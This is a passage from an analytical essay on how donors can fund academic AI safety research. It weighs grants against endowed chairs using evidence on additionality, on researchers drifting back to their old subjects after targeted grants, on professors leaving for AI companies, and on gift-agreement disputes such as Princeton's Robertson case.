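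Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has made the most direct argument that grants are more likely than endowed chairs to fund work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, called for making safety a respected academic field. In a comment on the post, Byrnes agreed with that goal but distinguished between funding a particular project led by a professor such as Russell or Jacob Steinhardt and endowing a professorship. He suspected that universities would spend the money for a professorship on "whatever their professors would have been doing anyway" and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He argued that a funder can judge a specific project on its merits and compare it with projects outside universities.

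The argument depends on universities being free to decide what a chair pays for, and they evidently are when the terms are loose. Penn State and Oxford both appointed existing professors, as did Canadian universities in most of the cases that Courty and Sim studied. Specifying a narrow subject doesn't always limit this freedom. *How Universities Misuse Donor Dollars*, an opinion piece in The Daily Economy, accuses the University of Missouri of using $5 million left for professorships in Austrian economics to hire people in other fields.

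But the evidence only partly supports Byrnes's suspicion. Ehrenberg and his colleagues found that for every 100 students outsiders supported, universities supported 22 or 23 fewer with their own money. If universities always spent outside money on what they would have done anyway, that number would have been 100. Money for professorships may be easier to redirect than student support, since it can cover a salary the university would have paid anyway. Even so, the University of Pennsylvania did add faculty with Whitaker's help, and paid most of the cost itself.

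Relabelling existing work as safety research is also at least as easy for a professor seeking a grant as for a candidate seeking a safety chair. A professor who wants $200,000 needs one convincing proposal, whereas the candidate has to show a committee several years of publications and then do the job in public.

The claim about merits is the weakest step in the argument. A reviewer can judge from a proposal that the research is good, but that doesn't show whether it would have happened without the grant. Often, the better the project and the more respected the professor, the more likely it is that somebody else would pay. This makes a grant's effect hard to judge for professors such as Russell and Steinhardt, who are both known for their work on safety. Byrnes is right that a project is easier to evaluate than a chair whose holder nobody knows yet. That is a good reason to expect better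 research from grants, but not necessarily higher additionality.

The best reply to Byrnes is a gift agreement that prevents a university from doing what he describes. The agreement would require the university to add a tenure-track post to the department's existing ones and fill it with someone from outside the university. It would define the field narrowly enough to exclude ordinary machine learning, and it would release the money only when the new professor signs a contract. A separate Canadian programme shows that universities will accept some terms of this kind. SSHRC/NSERC's *Evaluation of the Canada Excellence Research Chairs Program* (2020) describes awards of C$10 million over seven years, intended to attract world-class researchers. A summary by Canada Excellence Research Chairs (2020) lists new faculty positions among the results that host universities reported. The universities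 were describing their own performance, but they could hardly have given these chairs to professors they already employed.

A donor would also like a say in who gets the job, but that is harder to obtain. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy* (2022) recounts a dispute over a gift for research on global conflict, in which the university insisted that hiring was the "sole purview of the university and its faculty". Canadian universities accepted outside approval for the ordinary research chairs. A committee of experts reviewed every nominee and, Gingras reported, accepted 90 percent of them. This protected quality but did nothing to ensure that the chairs added researchers the universities would not otherwise have had, because the rules allowed them to nominate their own professors. A donor who can negotiate only one condition gains more from requiring an outside hire than from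 a seat on the search committee.

### Two worked examples

Suppose that a grant pays for five doctoral students for three years, so the donor takes credit for 15 student-years of safety research. One student carries on with an image-recognition project under a new title, which leaves 12. Without the grant, the professor would have put one student on safety anyway, and another funder would have paid for two more, for a total of 9:

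(12 − 9) / 15 = 20 percent

That looks poor, but the other funder still has the money for two students. If it supports two at a different safety lab, the field gains 6 more student-years:

(12 + 6 − 9) / 15 = 60 percent

If it spends the money on something other than safety, the answer stays at 20 percent.

For a new post, suppose the donor takes credit for ten years of a full safety lab. The department hires a woman who would otherwise have run the same kind of lab at a second university. The second university turns to its next choice, who has a 50 percent chance of being someone who brings a new safety lab into existence. On average that adds 5 lab-years:

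(10 + 5 − 10) / 10 = 50 percent

If a new chair goes to a researcher who would otherwise have taken a product job at an AI company, all of her safety research as a professor is due to the funding. If the department instead gives the chair to a safety professor it already employs, and uses the chair's income to pay her existing salary, none of her research is due to the funding, unless the chair stops her from leaving.

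These percentages can go straight into the earlier comparison of four pivot grants with one new faculty line. Before any allowance for additionality, the grants produced 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 lab-years, and the line produced *t* − 3 by the end of year *t*. If *g* is the additionality of the grants and *p* that of the post, the line catches up when

6g = p × (t − 3), so t = 3 + 6g/p

The two percentages affect the crossover year only through their ratio, so a donor who thinks both are half as high as claimed should still expect the same year.

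| Additionality of the grants | Post at 10 percent | Post at 50 percent | Post at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | year 15 | about year 5 | about year 4 |
| 60 percent | year 39 | about year 10 | year 7 |

The table assumes that the established professors stop working on safety when their grants end. If the grants have 60 percent additionality, raising the additionality of the post from 10 to 50 percent brings the crossover forward by 29 years, while raising it from 50 to 90 percent brings it forward by only about three more. A donor therefore doesn't need perfect terms in the gift agreement, but should turn down a university that won't promise to hire someone new.

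### More money for safety in 2025 and 2026

As safety funding has grown, grants to well-known professors have probably become less likely to fund work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Someone with a strong safety proposal can now approach AISI, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, among others. Percy Liang would have had far fewer funders to approach if Open Philanthropy had turned him down in 2017.

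Funding less prominent applicants is more likely to make a difference. Most of those who applied to AISI and OpenAI got nothing, so many projects still have no funder. A donor could ask AISI which of the 41 shortlisted proposals it most regretted turning down and pay for those. These projects would be slightly weaker than the winners, but at least one major funder would already have rejected them. Some of the 41 may succeed in AISI's planned next round, which weakens this argument a little. Funding professors who have never thought of applying should make even more difference, if a funder can find them and persuade them to start.

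Endowed safety posts have attracted much less money than grants, so a donor who pays for one is unlikely to be replacing another donor who would have funded it. The new funding has therefore probably reduced additionality more for grants than for posts so far.

Endowed posts may not keep this advantage, because a large increase in safety grants could reduce the need for them within several years. Departments like to hire people who can bring in grants, so more money for safety research makes safety candidates more attractive to departments using their own budgets. Universities with dozens of AI posts to fill may start hiring in safety without a donor's help. More donors would also be competing for the same few candidates, so each new chair would be more likely to move a safety professor from one university to another. No count of safety hires yet shows that the need for endowed posts is falling.

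## Whether professors return to their old subjects when a grant ends

In the comparison of four pivot grants with one new faculty line, the line catches up at about year 10 if all four professors drop safety when their money runs out. If just one of them carries on at the level the grant paid for, the grants keep adding 0.3 lab-years a year, and the crossover moves to about year 20:

3.6 + 0.3 × (t − 3.5) = 0.5 × (t − 3), so t ≈ 20

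If two professors continue working on AI safety after their grants end, the new faculty position never catches up. A donor therefore needs some idea of how often professors return to their old subjects afterward. The best numbers come from biomedical research, where targeted grants changed what scientists studied for about as long as the money lasted.

### How much of the lab changes subject

A professor who accepts a safety grant may change almost nothing about her lab or almost everything. An outsider can usually tell which from her students' projects and the funders she thanks in her papers.

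| What she commits | What an outsider can check | What probably happens when the grant ends |
|---|---|---|
| One side project | One student or postdoc writes all the safety papers | The project stops when that person leaves |
| A share of the lab | Several students have safety thesis topics, while others work for other funders | Current students finish, and new ones join the other projects |
| The whole lab | Nearly every new student works on safety, and she has let other grants lapse | She must find more safety money or rebuild an older programme |
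| Work she would do unpaid | She publishes safety papers that thank no safety funder | She continues on a smaller scale |

Liang's first grant from Open Philanthropy funded part of his lab. The Princeton grant for two of Elad Hazan's students looks more like a side project for Hazan.

Professors who move much of their lab to safety aren't always the ones who would continue without a grant. A professor might move her whole lab because the grant is generous, then move it back when a better one comes along. Another might have only one student on safety but continue that project for 20 years because she thinks it matters. The funder can use the first progress report to see how much of a lab has moved. It is harder to tell whether a professor believes in the work while the grant is running, so the best evidence is safety work from before the first grant.

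Some grantees never intend to change subject. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, which collects researchers' comments from several countries, one medical researcher described people who write large proposals to generate income and spend a small part of it on the basic research they care about. A professor who treats safety money this way keeps working on their old subject during the grant, rather than returning to it afterward.

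### Kyle Myers's study of targeted grants

The NIH mostly lets biomedical scientists propose their own subjects, but it also issues calls for research on narrow topics, such as therapies for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. It sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each call. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how scientists respond to these calls.

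Myers compared scientists whose NIH proposals were equally good but had different chances of being funded. The chances differed because expert panels score applications by type of science, but applications compete for the budget of a particular institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, and one institute may have more money left than another. Later differences between these scientists should therefore reflect the grant and not the applicant. Comparing winners with losers directly would be misleading, because the winners probably wrote better proposals.

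The comparison covered 4,949 applications to targeted calls and 29,488 to the NIH's open competitions, mostly from the early 2000s, according to Myers's online appendix. About 47 percent of the targeted applications won funding.

To measure whether winners moved towards the topic of the call, Myers used an algorithm that compares the text of two documents:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

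The sum runs over every topic *j*, and *w(j, a)* is the weight of that topic in document *a*. A topic gets more weight if the document mentions it often and few other documents mention it. Two abstracts about the same rare virus therefore score higher than two abstracts that both mention "patients".

Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for. Myers reports that both effects faded after four to five years. ACSH, an American group that writes about science and health, summarised an earlier working paper and put the increase in publications at 16 to 24 percent. It also says targeted grants typically last four years, so the change of direction seems to have ended at about the same time as the grants.

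The working paper and the published version differ on research quality. ACSH quotes the working paper as finding that targeted grants "create more not better science". In the published version's appendix, the analysis with the most controls shows that winning a grant raised the average standing of the journals a scientist published in by about 7 percent, in both targeted and open competitions.

These results are bad news for pivot grants, but there are several reasons to think they exaggerate how much researchers drift back to their old topics. The fade is a narrowing gap between winners and losers, which could happen because the losers caught up. A scientist who lost a targeted competition could revise the proposal and submit it to the open one. If enough losers did this and won, the gap would shrink even if every winner stayed with the new topic. But catching up is unlikely to be the whole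 explanation, because ACSH describes many researchers as returning to their "primary interests".

An average over about 2,300 winning applications can also hide a minority who stayed in their new subject. If one winner in ten had changed subject for good, the remaining effect might have been too small to detect, but a donor would still care about it. The appendix's graphs end five years after the award decision, so they can't show what any such minority did later.

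The text measure can also err in the other direction, because scientists who hold a targeted grant have a reason to use the funder's vocabulary in their abstracts and can stop when the grant ends. Some of the temporary change may therefore have been relabelling, in which case the grants redirected less research than the similarity scores indicate.

### $4 million for a 30 percent change

Myers also estimated how much money it takes to make scientists want to change direction. He matched potential applicants with targeted calls and looked at who applied to which. Only about 1 in 1,800 of the 20.2 million pairs led to an application.

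Scientists mostly applied to calls that resembled what they already did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1 percent of scientists whose work was most similar to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on applying of being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted applicants, but a typical difference in similarity mattered about three to nine times as much as a typical difference in funding across the appendix's checks that put both on a standard scale.

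Myers estimated the price of changing direction by measuring how much extra money made up for a given loss of similarity. In Myers's 2019 account, a scientist would need an expected award of roughly $4 million to accept a 30 percent change. The expected award is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a scientist with an even chance would need a prize of about $8 million. The NIH's common grants are much smaller.

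Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, which reproduces the working paper's abstract, puts the price at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding. That is the same $4 million over a four-year grant. The published version's appendix also gives the fourfold figure.

This money buys only a small change of subject. The appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project, while working on a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV would be an average one. According to the estimate, scientists would be equally willing to do the close project with ordinary funding or the average one with four times as much. A machine-learning professor who moves from image recognition to interpretability changes subject at least that much.

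Safety funders have recruited professors for far less than this. Liang's first grant was about a third of the sum. One explanation is that he and others offered only a fifth of their time. Another is that an open call attracts the professors who find it easiest to change subject. They cost the funder little and may be more likely to stay with the new subject, but some of them would have changed without the grant.

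Changing direction is also probably cheaper in machine learning than in biomedicine. Myers attributes the high cost in biomedicine partly to equipment, since single pieces of laboratory apparatus routinely cost more than $100,000, and partly to scientists' preferences and the limits of specialised knowledge. A machine-learning lab can use the same processors for safety research as for image recognition, so only preferences and specialised knowledge remain as obstacles. But the lower cost also makes it easier for professors to return to their old subjects when a grant ends.

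The published paper's abstract suggests that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. The working paper found only that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were "quite similar". In the appendix, applicants to targeted calls had published about as many papers as first or last author beforehand as applicants to open calls (17.3 against 17.5), but they published more afterwards (10.3 against 9.0). If safety grants attract similar people, a donor might get good value during the grant even from professors who later leave the subject.

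### Why professors go back

Students and postdocs do much of the work in a lab, and it stops when they leave. Suppose a professor hires two students and a postdoc on a four-year safety grant. By the end of year four, the postdoc has probably found a job and the students are writing their theses. To continue the safety work, the professor has to recruit new people and find money for them, and if her only secure grant is for computer vision, they will work on that.

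Wei Yang Tham, also at Harvard Business School, shows in *Science, Interrupted* (2020) how quickly a lab shrinks when grant money is late. He used payment records from American universities to compare NIH grants renewed more than 30 days late with those renewed on time. The sample included 362 renewals for professors with one major NIH grant, 74 of them late, and 687 for professors with several, 163 of them late.

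Professors with one grant whose renewal came late cut their spending well before the new money arrived. Over the two years around the grant's expiry, they spent 26 percent less in an average month than professors whose renewals came on time. At the worst point they spent 94 percent less, and they caught up about nine months after expiry. In the month after expiry, they paid about 64 percent fewer people from their NIH grants. Some of those people may have stayed in the lab on the university's own funds, since Tham couldn't see those payments. Doctoral students, for example, can often earn a stipend by teaching.

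Professors with several grants kept their spending stable and paid only about 19 percent fewer people in the month after a grant expired. Tham concludes that scientists can move money between grants to some extent. This protects staff but may not keep them working on the same subject. If a safety grant lapses and the professor moves her postdoc to a robotics grant, he keeps his job but presumably does more robotics. If she has no other grant, she may lose him altogether. Tham didn't measure research topics, so this is only a plausible reading of his results.

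He also found no clear effect on publications, though his estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. A delay of a few months may do little lasting harm if the grant then resumes. All the grants in his study resumed, but a professor at the end of a pivot grant often has no renewal to wait for.

Other funders may also favour the old subject. *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* quotes applicants who felt they needed so much preliminary evidence that they had to do half the work before winning a grant for it. A professor with 15 years of computer vision results can meet that demand more easily in vision than in safety. After a four-year pivot grant she will have some safety results, but after a one-year grant she will have hardly any.

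A rejected grant application can decide whether a researcher returns to an old subject. *Targeted, actionable and fair*, an interview study of how early-career researchers respond to reviewers' reports, found that an unsuccessful application was a strong signal to switch, often to another topic or discipline, especially when the rejection came without comments. Senior professors have more experience of rejection and may take it less personally, but a postdoc who hopes to continue the lab's safety work on his own fellowship is in much the same position as the interviewees.

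Researchers often stick with their original subjects even when funding moves elsewhere. In *Government funding of research beyond biomedicine*, Evan Balaban, a former NSF official, gives the example of neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural animal behaviour. The NIH used to fund work on a wide range of species but came to focus on standard laboratory animals and human disease. Researchers whose areas lost NIH support then applied to the NSF in larger numbers because they preferred changing funders to changing subjects. A vision researcher on a safety grant may well feel the same about vision.

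Some professors will leave safety before the grant ends. *Why researchers change direction*, by Josie Coburn of the Research on Research Institute, describes interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, who often changed direction between winning a grant and publishing the results. Almost all of them mentioned lucky accidents, and several mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to COVID-19. An American university can't order a tenured professor to change subject, but an unexpected result could lead her from interpretability into ordinary work on making models faster.

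### What might keep them in safety

The simplest reason for a professor to stay in AI safety is conviction. If she came to believe during her grant that advanced AI could be catastrophic, she will probably look hard for more safety funding. A funder can't guarantee that belief, but a long grant with time to read gives it more chance to develop. Coburn's interviewees who changed direction often credited the "protected space" their funding gave them. She concludes that funders who want to change the direction of research probably need to do more than target money at a problem, for example by supporting collaboration and tolerating failure.

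Students can also keep a lab in the subject for several years after the grant. A student who joins at the start of the third year of a four-year grant and takes six years to finish will stay until four years after the grant ends. Her professor has to keep supervising safety research during that time, and she can help newcomers to start. She may need a teaching assistantship to pay her stipend, but American computing departments pay for nearly all of those themselves. Relying on assistantships works better for theory than for experiments on large models, which need a computing budget that an assistantship doesn't provide.

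If the professor supervises three safety students and two of them stay in the field, the grant has had a lasting effect even if she returns to computer vision and never writes another safety paper. A funder who follows only the professors will miss this effect, which could easily be the larger part of the result for grants that mostly pay students.

Having several funders in a field also helps professors stay. When the NIH stopped supporting some kinds of neuroethology, researchers could still apply to the NSF. But Günther Zupanc, who interviewed Balaban, described a significant decline over 16 years in publications from government-funded research in the field. In AI safety, a professor whose grant ended in 2026 could apply to several other funders. She would also submit her safety papers to the same machine-learning conferences as her earlier ones, so she wouldn't have to give up her old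 audience.

This is probably the main reason to expect professors in AI safety to drift back to their old subjects less than Myers found at the NIH. The NIH's targeted calls seldom recurred, and its staff often used them to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants. A scientist who had finished a project on a neglected topic might have found no second call to apply to. However, the NIH let winners apply for continued funding and accepted open proposals on almost any biomedical topic, and the average winner's change of direction still faded.

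An individual professor also has fewer safety funders to turn to than it seems, because each funder has its own priorities. Someone who worked on weak human supervision for OpenAI might not fit a call about deceptive behaviour in language models. If several donors lost interest at the same time, professors would have to return to the NSF and companies, where a safety proposal competes with everything else in computing.

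### Evidence from safety grants

The careers of a few well-known professors can illustrate these possibilities, but they can't show how often grantees stay in AI safety. Liang kept working on safety, but Open Philanthropy renewed his grant, so we can't tell whether he would have continued without the renewal. Russell's safety research isn't evidence that grants create lasting commitment either, because he was committed to safety before his grant.

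The recipients of OpenAI's Fast Grants would make a better test, because most of them had no obvious way to renew and many of the awards have probably run out by now. Someone could count how many of the recipients' papers from 2026 and 2027 still concern safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, made a round of safety grants in 2015, so its recipients' work could be tracked over more than a decade to see whether they stayed in the field.

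Looking only at recipients could badly mislead a funder, though, because many machine-learning researchers have become interested in safety since ChatGPT appeared. As with additionality, a useful study would also follow applicants who narrowly missed a grant. If each figure is the share of a group's papers that concern safety, the share of the redirected work that survives is

(winners after − losers after) / (winners during − losers during)

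Suppose that during the grant, 50 percent of the winners' papers are about safety and 15 percent of the losers' are. Five years after the money ends, the figures are 30 and 20 percent. Then

(30 − 20) / (50 − 15) = 29 percent

A researcher who surveyed only the winners would find that their safety share had fallen from 50 percent to 30, and might report that 60 percent of the work had survived. In the lab-year comparison, the new faculty position never catches up with the grants if 60 percent of the work survives, but catches up at about year 25 if 29 percent does.

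The researchers would have to guard against relabelling, which may have affected Myers's measure. They could define safety research in advance and have the papers classified by readers who don't know which authors won grants. They could also record the funders listed in each paper's acknowledgements. If a professor writes safety papers on a vision grant, or with no grant at all, that is strong evidence that she has really changed subject.

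The study should follow students as well. Good Science Project describes research that links university payments to tax and employment records, so economists can trace everyone who worked in a lab, even those who have left academia. Those records would show whether a safety student went to an AI company or a bank, but someone would still have to ask her what she worked on there.

AISI's shortlist is a good place to start, but the groups are small, with 60 winners and 41 losers. If half of the winners and 30 percent of the losers were still working on safety five years after the grants ended, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 19 points. Combining data from several funders' calls would give a more precise answer. AISI or another funder could also draw lots among proposals its reviewers rate about equally, which would remove most of the doubt about whether winners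 were more committed to begin with.

A study of AISI's grantees would not produce results until the 2030s, too late for a donor deciding now. Studying the Fast Grants and the 2015 grants could give a rougher answer within months, if OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute agreed to share the names and review scores of rejected applicants.

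## Whether a new position stays with safety research

Many grant holders return to their old subjects when their grants end. A faculty position has no end date, but its holder or her successors may still move away from AI safety, because the university promises only that the job is permanent. She may lose interest in the subject, her tenure committee may push her towards work that is easier to publish, or a company may hire her. When she leaves, the university may give the position to someone in another field.

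### When the holder changes subject

Once a professor has tenure, she can leave AI safety, though any shift would probably be gradual. She might start with interpretability, notice that her method also makes models run faster, and find ten years later that her whole lab works on speed.

There doesn't seem to be a study of how often holders of endowed chairs change subject. The best-known chairholder in AI safety, Roger Grosse of Toronto, moved into the field from other research. He built his career on how neural networks behave during training and how to make that training faster and more reliable, and he writes on his University of Toronto web page that he is now applying this understanding to AI alignment. Nobody had to create a safety post to get him to do this, but a professor who can move into safety because AI is advancing quickly can also leave if something else looks more urgent.

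A donor can guard against a professor changing subject by separating the endowed title from the job. The professor keeps her tenure and salary for life, but she holds the title and its research money for five years at a time. Toronto's chair appears to work similarly. The University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* announced Grosse's new role while Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and the institute's first director, was finishing her term as chair.

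This safeguard fails if the endowment also pays the professor's salary. In the $6 million example, a dean who took away her title would have to find about $183,000 a year somewhere else, so he has a financial reason to accept her robotics research as safety research. The donor could ask the university to take over her salary when she gets tenure, so that the endowment pays for students and computing instead. Some universities will refuse because of the cost, and others because they see taking away the title as a penalty for using her academic freedom.

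### What a tenure committee rewards

An assistant professor might spend four of her years before tenure on a hard safety problem and produce nothing. A sensible person in her position picks problems that yield two or three conference papers a year. By the time she has tenure, her students, grants and reputation all depend on those problems.

The evidence that tenure pressure pulls new professors away from safety research is indirect. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of norms and practices in AI research, cites earlier work finding that AI researchers, especially those in or working with companies, increasingly concentrate on a small number of tasks and methods. A tenure committee used to those tasks may undervalue unusual safety research, but the finding is about the field in general and doesn't show that tenure committees caused the narrowing. Junior professors can also now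 publish well on some safety topics, such as interpretability, so the pressure may push them towards popular safety topics more than out of safety altogether.

The donor can avoid the problem by paying for someone who already has tenure, but such people are harder to hire. According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professor posts they tried to fill in 2025, or 78 percent. They filled 72 percent of full professor posts and 57 percent of associate professor posts, though they ran fewer than 50 searches at each of those ranks. Across all ranks, posts most often went unfilled because candidates turned the job down.

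If the department hires a junior professor, the donor can still make safety research less risky for her without telling the tenure committee how to vote. The gift could extend her start-up money until the tenure decision, so that she doesn't need a grant in another field, such as computer vision, in year four. The department could also agree to consult some safety researchers at other universities when it judges her work.

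### Departures to AI companies

In the summer of 2026, newspapers and magazines in several countries reported that large numbers of professors were leaving for AI companies. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that more than 80 current and former professors were at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Anthropic had recruited the head of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley. La Tercera's *Ken, Yoko y la IA* (2026), a newspaper column, reports that at least 22 professors had left well-known universities so far that year.

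For comparison, Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* reports that Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin identified 211 AI professors who took full-time or part-time industry positions between 2004 and 2018. That is about 14 a year. The 2026 reports also include mathematicians and physicists, so comparing the two figures would not measure how much faster AI professors are leaving now.

The most thorough study, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), linked publication records to US employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

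Pay is an obvious reason to leave a university for industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1 percent in universities (both in 2015 dollars). An endowment that pays out $270,000 a year cannot close that gap.

These departure rates probably overstate the risk for a professor, because the sample includes doctoral students and other researchers without permanent posts, many of whom never planned to stay. The Computing Research Association found that only 7.5 percent of the faculty that computing departments lost in 2025 went to industry, while 39 percent retired and 38 percent took academic jobs elsewhere. But its figures cover all of computing and predate the departures of 2026.

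The two sources can give a rough range. EAB, a consultancy for universities, cites a survey in which turnover among American tenure-track faculty in all fields was 6.3 percent in 2024. If 7.5 percent of those people went to industry, the yearly rate is

0.063 × 0.075 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 percent

If 0.5 percent of professors leave for companies each year, a new professor has about an 88 percent chance of staying for 25 years without doing so, compared with 42 percent if the rate is 3.4 percent. A safety professor is probably more likely to leave than the average computing professor, because several AI companies have safety teams that would want to hire her.

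She may be even more likely to move to another university, which should worry a donor less. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) followed 11,535 American professors who changed universities between 2011 and 2020. Moving changed where they did their research but did not systematically change how it went afterwards. If a safety professor moves from Wisconsin to Stanford and Wisconsin replaces her with another safety researcher, the field ends up with two safety professors.

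### What happens to the students

When a professor leaves for a company, students can lose both courses and an adviser. TuttoTech reports that universities have cancelled courses because nobody was left to teach them, and that students have fewer chances to work with leading researchers. It doesn't say how many doctoral students lost an adviser or what happened to them. A third-year student might follow her professor to the company as an intern, keep meeting him by video, or have to find a new adviser, who may know nothing about safety and suggest a different thesis.

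In the earlier example, a new professor trained 20 PhDs by year 25. If she leaves at the end of year 12, she has trained seven, and about six more students are partway through their degrees.

The professor may also work for both the university and a company. Before ChatGPT, the big corporate labs often let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time, so they could keep teaching and supervising students. Fortune (2025) found professors divided on whether this has changed. One of them, Bari of New York University, thinks these arrangements have become less common because companies now offer professors millions of dollars to work full-time.

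### Does the research stop or move?

Grosse works part-time on Anthropic's alignment team. A doctoral student whom he and Geoffrey Hinton supervised has since joined the same team, according to the student's University of Toronto web page. Both still work on safety, and they presumably have better access to advanced models than they would have had at Toronto alone. Grosse's funders don't seem to mind the arrangement. *Roger Grosse*, Schmidt Sciences' page on its 2024 senior fellow, lists both Toronto and Anthropic as his institutions.

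Some safety research may require a professor to move to a company. Anca Dragan, an Open Philanthropy grantee at Berkeley, later joined Google DeepMind. She wanted the data, computing power and budget that safety research on the most advanced models requires, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Her case also shows that companies recruit grant-funded professors, so a donor can't avoid losing professors to companies by funding grants instead of chairs.

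Some professors return to their universities after working at AI labs. David Duvenaud used to lead Anthropic's alignment evaluations team. He now co-directs the institute where Grosse holds his chair, and LawZero's *David Duvenaud* lists him as an associate professor at Toronto. But the Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez expects most colleagues who have joined AI labs on leave to stay in industry. He said it would be hard to give up a company's resources to work with poorly equipped graduate students, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

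When a safety researcher leaves a university for industry, the public mainly loses open research and independence. Akcigit and colleagues found that, three years after moving to industry, AI researchers were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year than similar researchers who had moved between universities. The drop may be smaller for safety researchers, since TuttoTech reports that the papers companies still release tend to be about safety. But *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes company research as concentrating on alignment and testing before release, with less attention to problems that appear once people are using a system, such as bias.

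Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what AI companies build. A professor employed by Anthropic can advise a government about AI, but people will reasonably discount what she says about Anthropic. So when a safety professor joins a company's safety team, a donor who mainly wants better alignment methods loses little and may even gain, while one who wants independent critics and a steady supply of PhDs loses most of what the gift was meant to fund.

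If a professor resigns, the department can search for someone else to fill the post. A long leave is worse, because she still holds the post and the department can't replace her. A gift agreement could limit leave to two years and require that the chair's income support her students while she is away. It could also set a minimum share of time on campus, perhaps half, for professors who work part-time at a company. But if the minimum is too high, the best candidates may turn the job down, and professors already in the post may resign.

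Companies that hire professors have sometimes paid the universities they came from. 이 reports in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원* that Google gave $600,000 to Hinton's research group at Toronto shortly before announcing that it had bought his start-up. After Apple bought a company founded by Carlos Guestrin, a professor at the University of Washington, the university gained a $1 million fund for a professorship in his name. The income from the fund is far too little to pay for his replacement.

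### The Robertson family and Princeton

When a chairholder retires, the university writes a new job advertisement, possibly 30 years after the gift. By then the donor may be dead, and the department may badly need someone to teach databases. Without openly breaking the agreement, it can hire a specialist in self-driving cars and call that AI safety. The University of Missouri faced an accusation of this kind over its professorships in Austrian economics. The most expensive dispute was at Princeton, over a whole graduate programme.

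In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave $35 million in stock to support the graduate programme of Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School. The gift was meant to prepare graduates for careers in government, especially in international relations (Liao 2008, *Princeton Settles Endowment Lawsuit*). A separate Robertson Foundation held the money, and its board oversaw how Princeton spent it. By June 2008 the fund had grown to more than $900 million (Princeton Alumni Weekly, *Robertson lawsuit settled*).

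Her son William and other relatives sued in July 2002, arguing that Princeton had not used the money for its intended purpose. According to Princeton, however, William first objected to the plan for managing the investments, and only later challenged the university's right to decide how best to support the programme.

The two sides settled in December 2008, about six weeks before the trial was due to start. Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008) sets out the terms. The Robertson Foundation would repay $40 million of the family's legal fees over three years. Starting in 2012, it would also provide $50 million over seven years for a new charity to prepare students for government service. The rest of the money went into a fund that Princeton alone controls. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that Princeton's own legal costs came to more than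 $40 million, and that its president, Shirley Tilghman, estimated fees could have reached $60 million a side if the case had continued.

Neither side clearly won. The NonProfit Times' *Princeton, Foundation Settle Donor Intent Case* reports that the new charity has the same charter as the original foundation but no tie to Princeton, so the family could try again to carry out Marie Robertson's wishes with a small part of her gift. Princeton kept most of the money and full authority over academic decisions. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the university had misused the gift.

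The donor of a single chair could not afford a lawsuit like this. Each side spent more than $40 million on lawyers, over six times the $6 million endowment in the earlier example. The Robertsons also had a stronger position than most donors, with a separate foundation and a board that oversaw spending, and still took six years to reach a settlement.

The purpose of the gift was also hard to enforce because Princeton was spending money on a graduate school of public affairs, and "preparing graduates" for government leaves open how many of them have to work there. If the donors and the university had agreed on a minimum share, they could at least have checked whether the school met it.

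### What a gift agreement can bind

A donor who funds a chair in AI safety has the most bargaining power before signing, so the agreement needs terms that someone can check decades later without a lawsuit.

| Term | How it might work | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Every advertisement for the post asks for a record in AI safety | The department judges which applicants qualify |
| Title and income | The holder keeps both for five years, renewable while she works on safety | The university won't enforce it if the endowment pays her salary |
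| Reporting | The university sends a yearly list of papers, students and leave | Reports reveal a change of subject but don't stop it |
| Return of funds | If nobody working on safety holds the chair for three years, the capital goes to a named charity | Somebody has to notice and insist |

A donor cannot use the agreement to dictate what a tenured professor studies or concludes, or to choose who holds the position next. A university that signed such terms would be giving up academic freedom, and good candidates would probably avoid the position. The agreement can only attach conditions to the money and the title.

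The last term in the table is stronger if the named charity is an AI safety organisation. The charity would stand to gain $6 million, so it would have a reason to read the yearly reports long after the donor has died. It would also have a reason to complain too readily, so the agreement should let an independent panel decide whether the holder's work counts as safety research. Gift law varies between American states, and a donor's heirs often can't sue unless the agreement gives them that right, so the agreement should state who can enforce it.

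### Defining safety research for 30 years

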